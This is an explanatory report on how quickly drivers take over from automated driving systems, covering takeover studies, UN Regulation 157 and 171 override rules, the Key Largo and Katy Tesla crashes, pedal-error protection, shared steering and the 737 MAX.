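The average takeover time is 2.8 seconds in the consistent group and 3.4 in the varied one, but the varied group has about 15 times as many drivers who still aren't in control after ten seconds. With a million takeovers a year, that would be 42,000 late drivers instead of 2,800. A designer needs to know how many drivers are slow and how slow they are, and needs a plan for them, because no practical time budget will cover them all.

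### What makes takeovers slower or faster

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time in the model by Ayoub and colleagues. High urgency cut the predicted time by almost a second, and low urgency raised it by almost 1.5 seconds. Earlier reviews found that each additional second of time budget lengthened takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so drivers keep most of the added second as a margin.

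Drivers take longer to take over when they are holding a phone or tablet than when the device is mounted, because they have to put it down first. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, people also took longer when their other task was visual, whereas experiments with purely auditory tasks have found times similar to those with no task. Carmakers could let drivers watch films only on the car's own screen, because the system can switch that screen off when it issues a take-over request but can't remove a phone from the driver's hand.

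Drivers also respond faster to sound or vibration than to a visual message alone, as one would expect when they are looking at something else. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), included in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers watching a video took over in 2.42 seconds after a visual signal and 1.88 seconds after a visual signal with vibration. Adding sound to the visual signal and vibration brought no further gain (1.95 seconds). The standard deviation within each condition was between 0.8 and 1.3 seconds, so takeover times varied more among drivers than between signals.

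Heavier traffic slows takeovers because the driver has more to check before acting. The evidence on age is much less consistent. Körber and colleagues (2016), whose results also appear in the review, tested younger and older drivers at 120 km/h. The table gives average takeover times in seconds for drivers with no other task.

| Traffic | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.41 |
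| Medium | 3.32 | 3.41 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.41 |

Going from light to heavy traffic added roughly a second to takeover time, and age made no significant difference. Li and colleagues (2018) did find a significant age difference among people who had been reading, with younger drivers taking 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33. In the reanalysis by Ayoub and colleagues, predicted times rose with age up to about 45 and then fell. Few of the studies had participants older than that, so the fall may just reflect which older people volunteer for driving experiments.

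Sleepiness affects how well drivers take over as well as how quickly. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that gave drivers five seconds to take over, fatigued drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher crash risk than alert ones. Banning all other activities wouldn't necessarily help, because a moderately engaging task can counteract the fatigue that comes from passively watching the road, according to Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*. A driver who has been reading email may therefore be better prepared than one who has watched the road for an hour, provided that they can put the phone down quickly.

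Practice consistently makes people faster at taking over, which is encouraging for training, but it also means that experiments probably overstate how well drivers would do on the road. Participants in a study by Gruden and colleagues took over four times in each 16-minute drive. In real life, a driver might go weeks without a request and then get one in the rain while a child is asking for something from the back seat.

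Most of this research took place in simulators, which allow dangerous tests that no ethics committee would approve on a road. A simulated crash hurts nobody and people know that something is likely to happen, so it is hard to say in which direction simulators distort the results. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' vehicles and found an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Those were test vehicles whose trained drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so the gap doesn't show how quickly an ordinary owner would respond.

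The experiments also differ in what they measure. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, measured how long drivers took to press a "takeover" button. Videos and work messages produced different eye movements but no significant difference in reaction time. However, pressing a button requires no decision about traffic, and the researchers could use data from only 27 of their 42 participants.

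### How long recovery takes

The meta-analyses measure only the time to the driver's first control input, when the car is often not yet being driven steadily. Gruden and colleagues measured how long drivers then took to stabilise, using 704 simulator takeovers by 58 drivers who had been playing a puzzle game on a phone. The drivers' gaze settled on the road about two seconds after they took over. Their steering took about eight seconds to settle, and their speed took eight to ten. Adding a typical takeover time of 2.7 seconds gives about eleven seconds from the request to steady steering, well beyond the common seven-second time budget.

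Other studies have found slower recoveries. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, reported that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over.

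The methods explain some of this disagreement. Gruden and colleagues treated steering as stable once it no longer differed significantly from later readings, but the last of those readings began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so their study couldn't have detected a recovery that took 40 seconds. It also used city streets, where many of the takeovers were for crossings or parking, and drivers would change speed for those anyway.

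Slow recovery doesn't make a crash inevitable, since a driver whose steering is slightly uneven can still brake for a row of cones. But changing lanes between lorries or steering along a narrow diversion requires accurate control just after the handover, when the driver's control is worst.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

Because drivers and situations vary so much, some researchers want the system to estimate how long each takeover will take and to issue its request accordingly. The proposed rule is

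time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for braking or changing lanes after the driver's first input. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) used a simulator to look for a suitable buffer. Their 57 participants took over at 100 km/h, seven seconds from a crash blocking the lane, in three traffic densities and while doing memory tasks at three levels of difficulty. Everyone avoided a collision, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, came closer to the obstacle and felt less safe.

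Driving was smoothest and drivers were most satisfied when the buffer, the time left after the driver took over, was five or six seconds. This does not establish that a longer buffer causes better driving. Every driver had the same seven-second budget, so a six-second buffer meant that the driver had taken over within one second. Quick drivers may brake more smoothly because they are more skilled, or because the scene was easy to understand. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to randomly assign different budgets to similar drivers.

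The drivers mostly said they would have preferred longer than seven seconds. The researchers used their answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule matched drivers' preferences with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds. But it has an awkward drop just above three seconds, so a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower driver at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

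An adaptive system would also have to predict how long each individual driver needs, whereas the model by Ayoub and colleagues predicts averages and still has a typical error of about 0.8 seconds. Underestimating the time a slow driver needs is more dangerous than overestimating the time a quick one needs, so it would be safer for the system to allow extra time. But if the request comes very early, people may treat it as a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable.

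The most important limit on the driver's warning time is how early the system recognises that a handover is needed. It can warn of the end of a motorway several minutes ahead because the motorway is on the map. If it first recognises a stopped lorry from five seconds away, the driver has at most five seconds to take over, whatever the system predicts about the driver.

### Takeovers without a request

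Supervising drivers take over without being asked, and recordings show how they do so in real traffic. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 twenty-second clips of 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip is centred on the moment partial automation disengaged. In about two thirds of the clips, the carmaker's system was driving. In the rest, it was openpilot, driver assistance software that owners add themselves. The researchers excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 takeovers.

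In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how these systems work, since pressing the brake normally switches them off. Still, a logged disengagement is often a response to the driver's action, so an investigator who assumed that the system disengaged first would often be wrong.

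The researchers also measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than it had in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

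A driver can be braking correctly while this figure gets worse. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is three seconds. The driver brakes at 2 m/s² while the car ahead holds its speed. One second later, the gap is 21 metres and the closing speed is 8 m/s:

21 / 8 ≈ 2.6 seconds

Braking at 5 m/s² instead would leave a gap of 22.5 metres closing at 5 m/s, which is 4.5 seconds. For the time to collision to start rising at once in this example, the driver has to brake harder than

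(closing speed)² / gap = 10² / 30 ≈ 3.3 m/s²

The 78.5% isn't evidence that taking over made the situation more dangerous, because cars closing on something usually get nearer to it before the gap stops shrinking, and nobody knows what the systems would have done if the drivers had left them on. About three quarters of the conflicts had eased within five seconds. The finding is a reason to keep emergency braking ready during and after a transfer of control, while the driver's braking is still building up.

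Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous takeovers on video. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those, the recorded signals omitted the vehicle visible on video, showed it late or didn't match it. The recordings don't show which component was at fault, but a system that fails to register the vehicle ahead has no basis for warning the driver about it.

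*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a track test near Chengdu, China, that found the same weakness in warnings. The researchers drove two Level 2 cars around bends at up to 120 km/h and towards obstacles at 60 or 100 km/h. Neither car issued a takeover request. The researchers treated other warnings as requests, and on the bends these came only about half a second before the car left its lane. A car at 120 km/h travels less than 17 metres in that time, and even in the fastest condition in the meta-analysis, drivers took an average of 0.69 seconds to take over. The cars also switched off lane keeping as soon as they gave the warning.

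At 60 km/h, neither car recognised or warned of an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, and the test drivers had to intervene. The two drivers were experienced and knew what was coming, so the test is better evidence about the cars than about people.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds for steering hazards and 4.12 seconds for obstacles ahead. Both minimums are weakly supported. They include 1.40 seconds, the average time remaining when test drivers took over in front of unrecognised obstacles, but those drivers had been told to wait until no more than two seconds remained. The 4.12-second minimum also adds a meta-analysis average of 2.72 seconds, which is too short for slower drivers.

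The researchers based the bend test on a crash in October 2022. A car under partial automation took a curved motorway ramp at 111 km/h without slowing. Its steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before the impact and the rest of the system 0.65 seconds later, with no warning either time. The driver braked and steered in the last 0.75 seconds, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. This driver was supposed to be supervising, but a Level 3 driver would have been allowed to look at something else, so a Level 3 car must not give up control in this way.

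### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, the main form of conditional automation approved in Europe. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. (It also has rules on when a driver's input overrides the system, which belong with the question of conflicting commands.)

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. If something unexpected happens, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The system keeps driving in the meantime. It must escalate the warning within four seconds, and the escalated warning must include something the driver can feel, such as vibration.

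If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre. If nobody does, the car stays where it stopped, and the system won't work again until someone restarts the vehicle.

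The system also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. If it detects too few in 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. This should detect many sleeping drivers before the car urgently needs them to take over.

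The ten-second rule covers the slowest drivers, which no fixed time budget could do. By the time the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment responded, the car would already have been stopping or have stopped. That is much better than a car that drives on with nobody in control, though it can leave a stationary car in a motorway lane. In the invented example above, the car would begin stopping in 2,800 of a million takeovers for the consistent group and 42,000 for the varied group.

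The rule also requires the system to detect hazards far ahead. The table shows how far a car travels if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A map can warn the system of a motorway exit 524 metres ahead, but sensors often can't detect a fallen load from that distance. A car at 130 km/h that first detects a stopped lorry 250 metres away will reach it in under seven seconds, so the driver is not guaranteed ten seconds to take over. The regulation therefore requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, with full braking force if necessary.

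In practice, the driver on call is there for problems that develop slowly. The system has to deal with sudden hazards alone, including those it has never encountered. If it doesn't recognise a hazard, the driver gets no request to take over and has no duty to be watching the road.

Butmee and colleagues and Pipkorn and colleagues, both cited by Gruden and colleagues, found some situations in which drivers almost never regained stable control. They recommended that the car stop in these situations without asking the driver to take over. The case for this is strong when the car can stop safely. Where it can't, as in the middle lane of a busy motorway, even a clumsy driver may be able to reach a safer place.

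### Why some carmakers are leaving and others arriving

As of December 2026, European carmakers were withdrawing conditional automation while Chinese carmakers were introducing it. Those withdrawing it included Mercedes-Benz, the first company to win approval for a system under Regulation 157, and BMW, which cited weak demand. Carmakers have a motive to blame demand rather than their technology, but BMW's explanation is believable.

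The early European systems worked only on motorways, in good conditions and at limited speeds. BMW's worked only up to 60 km/h, which in effect confined it to traffic jams. Buyers paid thousands of euros to look away from the road for a small part of their driving, and still couldn't sleep or move to the back seat. A higher maximum speed would make such a system far more useful, but going from 60 to 130 km/h multiplies the distance the car has to plan for by about 2.6, as the table shows.

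Conditional automation also costs the manufacturer more. The company takes on some of the responsibility for crashes, and the car has to keep driving for several seconds after a component fails, which usually requires backup steering, brakes and power supplies. A supervised system such as MB.Drive Assist Pro avoids most of these costs and works on many more roads. Many customers seem to prefer a system that helps with nearly the whole journey, even though they have to watch it.

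In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters that, after early tests on its own employees, the company had stopped developing systems that relied on a driver to take over. Cameras had recorded the employees putting on makeup, using their phones and, in one case, falling asleep.

In China, the government is managing the introduction of Level 3 systems through pilots and test permits. Most new Chinese cars have Level 2 functions, so partial automation no longer sets a brand apart, which probably gives manufacturers a commercial reason to try Level 3. Chinese manufacturers are at an earlier stage than the European companies, which had already put their systems on sale to private buyers. A pilot fleet like the Arcfox one can reveal early problems with the handover on particular expressways, but it can't show whether private owners will pay for a system that may require them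 to take over at any moment.

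## What happens when driver and system give conflicting commands

Drivers who take over without being asked often do so because the system isn't doing what they want. The supervising driver approaching the closed ramp might steer left to stay on the freeway while the system follows its map and steers right, towards the cones. The front wheels can only point one way, so the car's designers have to decide beforehand whose command reaches them. Engineers call this arbitration, and it usually works differently for the brake, the accelerator and the steering wheel.

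### One rule for each control

Sensors measure how far the driver presses each pedal and how hard they turn the steering wheel, and software compares these inputs with the system's commands. Depending on which control the driver uses and how forcefully, the input may switch the whole system off, override one function while the others stay on, or be too weak to have any effect.

Braking switches off most partial automation systems, but the European approval rules in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) don't require this. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking must override the system's, and the system can't resume control of the speed until the driver takes a further action, such as pressing a button. Lane centring may stay on throughout.

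If the driver presses the accelerator hard enough to call for more acceleration than the system is applying, the car usually speeds up until the driver releases the pedal, and then the system resumes control of the speed. This is useful when the car is slow to move off at a junction. But in many cars, the system's cruise control won't brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator, even though the car is still steering itself.

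Steering needs a threshold, because a hand resting on the wheel applies some force all the time and so does a bump in the road. Below the threshold, the system simply steers back to its own path. Above it, the driver's steering prevails. A low threshold lets a careless knee override the system, while a high one could leave a frail driver unable to steer around a hazard. Regulation 171 sets an upper limit of 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 5 kg bag. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, this is a torque of

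50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton metres

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets separate rules for conditional automation because the person in the driver's seat may not be watching the road.

| Driver's input | Partial automation (Regulation 171) | Conditional automation (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking harder than the system | Overrides speed control until the driver restores it; steering may stay on | Overrides speed control and starts a takeover request; switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
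| Pressing the accelerator | Overrides speed control until the driver lets go; steering may stay on | May override speed control and starts a takeover request; switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Turning the wheel firmly | Overrides steering, at no more than 50 newtons | Overrides steering and switches the system off |
| Turning the wheel slightly | May make a small correction, such as around a pothole | No override below a threshold of force and duration |

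### What the car still controls after a partial override

A partial override can leave a driver unsure what the car is still doing. Cruise control and lane centring can each be working or overridden, and emergency braking can be available or cancelled, which makes eight combinations. The driver has to work out which one applies from icons and chimes, or from how the car behaves. If the wheel is still turning by itself, the driver may naturally assume that the car will also brake.

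The same input can also have different effects in different modes. On the road, pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster, but in one of Toyota's automatic parking systems it makes the car stop. This is a sensible precaution in a car park, where the driver has no reason to press the pedal, but it means the driver needs to know which mode the car is in.

### The Key Largo crash

A driver partly overrode Tesla's Autopilot before a fatal crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. He was driving home in a Model S with Autopilot on, along a two-lane country road where the system limited the car to 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. This overrode the cruise control, but the car kept steering itself, according to Judge Beth Bloom's summary of the evidence in *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern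 District of Florida, 2025).

The driver then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction, left the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Sixty-six seconds before the crash, roughly a mile back, the car had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. Its only later warning was a visual alert when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. Its sensors had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The forward collision warning and emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph, but neither activated.

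Tesla and the victims' lawyers disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. Engineers and lawyers with the car's records were still disputing this six years later, so the driver can't have had much chance of knowing the answer on the road. He testified that he knew he was responsible for driving but thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He had pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way down, which doesn't look like a deliberate decision to give up automatic braking.

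Distraction would probably have been enough to cause the crash, even without any confusion. The driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. Under the assumptions used for the Ford crashes, a car at that speed needs about 320 feet to stop. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he had often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again.

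### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly liable. The jury assigned the company 33% of the responsibility, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs.

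Tesla's defence relied heavily on the override. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), the company said the driver had been "speeding and overriding the car's system" while looking for his phone. The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for, had no camera-based driver monitoring, and did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane.

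Business groups supporting Tesla answer these points in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They reasonably object that none of the three features was standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. They also assert that the driver overrode every safety feature in the car, but the two sides disputed whether that was true of emergency braking.

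The override also does little to explain the missing collision warning. The car could have sounded a chime to warn the driver about the Tahoe while still responding to the accelerator. That warning might not have saved Benavides Leon, but it would have had a better chance than a message a mile earlier.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there was no report of a ruling by early December 2026.

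### Accidental and deliberate override under Regulation 157

In a Level 3 car, an input is more likely to be accidental, because the driver may be turning round to talk to a child or reaching for a drink. If the driver switched the system off by accident, nobody would be driving. Regulation 157 therefore requires protection against accidental deactivation, such as a button that the driver must hold down or press twice. The car must also ensure the driver has control of the steering, for instance by checking for a hand on the wheel.

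The steering threshold must include a force and a duration, and take account of whether the driver is attentive. The regulation counts drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road or checking the mirrors, or if their head movements show they are concentrating on driving. It leaves the numbers to the manufacturer, who must justify them to the organisation that tests the car. For example, a manufacturer might accept 3 newton metres for a fifth of a second from someone watching the road, but require 6 newton metres for half a second from someone watching a film.

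Firmly pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator immediately starts a takeover request. Until the driver takes over, the system keeps control of whatever the driver has not overridden. If an attentive driver takes hold of the wheel during the request, the system may switch off without further input.

When the system switches off, the car must not fall back automatically to partial automation. This prevents some of the confusion at Key Largo, because a driver who has taken over from a Level 3 system can't be left with a car that still steers but no longer controls its speed. The car may still fade out its steering support gradually, and it must leave emergency braking and stability control on.

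### When the system may resist the driver

The introduction to UN Regulation 157 states that the driver can override the system at any time, but later clauses allow exceptions. If the system detects that a driver's input is creating an imminent risk of collision, it may reduce or block the effect of that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. Manufacturers can set different rules for severe failures, as long as they declare those rules and the testers assess them.

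"Imminent" has an exact meaning here. It covers a collision that the car could not avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². For a stationary obstacle, this means a distance of less than

distance = v² / (2 × 5)

which is 28 metres at 60 km/h and 130 metres at 130 km/h. The system therefore has no licence under this clause to block a driver who is merely heading for trouble further down the road.

These exceptions are optional, so a manufacturer can get approval for a car that stops its driver from swerving into a lorry or for one that follows the driver's steering.

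The blocking rule is riskier when the system fails to recognise a rare hazard. Suppose the Level 3 car at the closed ramp hasn't recognised the cones or the worker behind them. The driver happens to look up, sees the worker and swerves left, where another car is alongside. The system correctly detects that the swerve will cause a collision and blocks it, so the car carries on towards the worker. Scraping the other car would probably have done less harm, but the system can't compare the two dangers if it has detected only one. However, the clause should protect a sleepy driver who jerks the wheel towards a lorry, and the steering input alone may look the same in both cases.

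### Emergency braking and the accelerator

Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that can act whether or not the car is driving itself. Under UN Regulation 171, a partial automation system must not suppress it, but the driver often can override it. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in passenger cars, lets a driver interrupt the braking with a positive action such as pressing the accelerator all the way down. Tesla's owner's manual lists hard acceleration and sharp steering among the actions that release the emergency brakes.

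Drivers can have good reasons to override automatic braking with the accelerator. A driver may need to get off a level crossing, or may see that the car is braking for a harmless steel plate while a truck follows close behind. But someone who presses the accelerator by mistake gives the system the same signal. Such drivers believe their foot is on the brake, so they tend to push harder when the car surges forward.

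Engineers have developed pedal-error protection for cases where a driver presses the wrong pedal. The simpler method uses sensors to detect obstacles. If a driver in a car park presses the accelerator hard while facing a wall, software cuts the power and may apply the brakes. Autovista24's *Toyota launches new acceleration suppression system* (2020) reports that Toyota introduced this method in new cars in 2012, offered a version for existing cars in 2018, and in July 2020 added a method that works without an obstacle.

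When there is no obstacle, the software has to judge the driver's intention from how the pedal moves and what the driver did beforehand. A sudden, deep press is suspicious. It is less suspicious if the driver has just released the brake, switched on the indicator or started up a hill, according to Japan Today's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents*. A driver who indicates and then accelerates hard is probably overtaking.

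The base-rate problem that affects hazard detectors also applies to systems that suppress mistaken accelerator presses. Drivers rarely floor the accelerator on purpose a metre from a shop window, but many do it to join a motorway, so suppressing the accelerator on a slip road would almost always be a dangerous false alarm. This helps explain why current systems have a limited speed range. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* reports that they work only from a standstill to creeping speed. In simulator trials of a version for higher speeds, the software never intervened wrongly in city driving, but it suppressed only about 45% of abrupt presses on a highway. All the participants were young adults.

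Toyota reported in 2017 that its obstacle-based system had cut pedal-error accidents in car parks by about 70%, based on a comparison of Japanese cars with and without it. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and people who pay for a safety option may drive more carefully anyway. It also doesn't cover errors at higher speeds.

Regulators have judged the evidence strong enough to act on. A UN regulation on pedal error took effect on 23 June 2025, and United Nations (2024) lists 59 parties to it. Japan will require protection against pedal error in new automatic cars from September 2028. Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. Electric cars may make the mistake more serious, because they can typically accelerate much faster than petrol cars. TRL's *Pedal Misapplication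 Study* raises this possibility for Britain, but only three of the pedal-error crashes in its detailed records involved hybrid or electric vehicles, so this remains a prediction.

### The Katy crash

In the Katy crash of 19 June 2026, the driver overrode Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The crash happened at about 8:03 p.m., in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road. Rose Hollow Lane has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car, a 2025 Tesla Model 3, went straight on and struck a house at more than 70 mph. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room, and left the driver with minor injuries.

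Tesla's head of AI software put the car's speed at 73 mph. If the car was doing 30 mph when the driver floored the accelerator, and then accelerated at an average of 4 m/s², it reached 73 mph in under five seconds and about 110 metres. It would have hit the house with almost six times the energy of a car at the speed limit.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, writes that the pedal data suggest the software was not to blame, while The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* treats them as clearing the software. The data show that the command to accelerate came from the driver, but not why the driver gave it, whether the car detected the end of the road, or whether another safety function should have stopped it.

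The driver told police about passing out, The Next Web reports, but investigators also found searches on the driver's phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The driver faces a manslaughter charge, and Avila's family is suing both the driver and Tesla. A deliberate press, a press of the wrong pedal and a loss of consciousness would all produce the same 100% reading. Only the deliberate press would be a real command. In the other two cases, a system that obeyed the pedal would not be carrying out anyone's decision.

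Existing pedal-error protection would probably not have helped if the car was already moving at normal street speed, but a speed-based rule might have. For instance, while the system is on, the car could cap its speed at 20 mph over the limit on residential streets, or stop accelerating once it detects that the road ends ahead. Drivers sometimes need sudden power, but it is hard to think of an emergency that requires driving towards a house at 70 mph. The rule would still depend on correct maps and sensors, and a driver could avoid it by switching the system off first, unless it also applied to manual driving.

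Marquette Law School compares the Katy crash with the one in Key Largo because in both cases the driver was pressing the accelerator and the car ran off the end of a road into a large stationary object. But the Key Largo driver pressed the pedal lightly for at least half a minute and then looked away, whereas the Katy driver pressed it to the floor. Preventing crashes like Key Largo mainly requires better warnings and monitoring, but preventing crashes like Katy may require a car that overrides the driver's accelerator input.

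### Sharing the steering wheel

A designer doesn't have to choose between the driver's command and the system's. In shared control, both act on the steering at once. A simple version gives each a weight:

T = α × T(driver) + (1 − α) × T(system)

T is the total steering torque, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the driver has full authority, and at α = 0 the system does.

Suppose the driver at the closed ramp pushes left with 3 newton metres while the system pushes right with 4. Counting left as positive, the result with equal weights is

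0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = −0.5

so the car drifts slightly right, towards the cones. With α = 0.8, the total is 1.6 and the car moves left. The driver prevails whenever α is above about 0.57. A designer could raise α when the driver is watching the road and lower it when the driver seems drowsy.

Blending works well when the driver's and system's commands are nearly the same, as in ordinary lane keeping, but it can fail badly when the car could safely pass an obstacle on either side. If the driver steers left with 3 newton metres of torque and the system steers right with 3, blending them with equal weights gives zero torque, and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

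In a conventional car, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the driver and the electric motor physically push against each other. The driver overpowers the motor if its torque is limited. A steer-by-wire car has no such connection during normal driving, and software can set α to any value, including zero.

Sharing control is harder in an emergency because the driver has no time to feel what the system is doing. Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015), in *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, put 40 people in a driving simulator and exposed them to an unavoidable collision, during which the system steered automatically to make the crash less severe. The first time, most gripped the wheel hard or steered against the system, which made the intervention less effective. Afterwards, most were not aware that the system had steered.

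The drivers hadn't noticed the system, so they probably weren't disagreeing with it. Tensing up when the wheel suddenly moves seems close to a reflex. When the researchers told participants to hold the wheel loosely and repeated the drive, significantly more of them held it loosely. This is mildly encouraging for training, but the participants had just received the instruction and knew what was coming. An owner who read the same advice in a manual two years ago may well grip the wheel anyway.

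A driver's reflex to stiffen their grip on the wheel spoils a good intervention, but it also limits the damage from a bad one. With steer-by-wire, the software can ignore the driver's torque for a second or two while it swerves, which also prevents the driver from correcting a swerve that the system should never have started.

### Airbus, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft designers faced the same choice decades earlier. In modern Airbus airliners, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or flying slowly enough to stall, however far the pilot pushes the stick.

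Boeing's 777 also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but the pilot can override their limits. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can still bank further by pushing harder. The extra force serves as a warning, much like a firm steering threshold in a car.

A China Airlines flight in 1985 shows why someone might want to exceed a limit. After an engine lost power over the Pacific, the crew lost control of their Boeing 747, which fell about 30,000 feet. The aircraft underwent about 5 g, twice its design limit, but the crew recovered and everyone survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made the recovery slower. But hard limits on banking might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over in the first place.

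Hard limits also depend on good sensor data. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped their protection against stalling. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The crew lost the protection in the kind of rare situation where they most needed it, and they had seldom flown without it.

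The 737 MAX had mostly conventional controls, and Boeing intended pilots to have the final say. But Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the software more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and the crash killed 189 people.

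Pilots could override MCAS. Switches on the control column moved the stabiliser back, but the software could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two other switches cut off the stabiliser's electric motor and kept it off. Pulling back on the column would have stopped some other unwanted stabiliser movements, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening while alarms sounded and the aircraft repeatedly dived.

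Pilots knew about MCAS by March 2019, when another false reading triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew used the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They switched the electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

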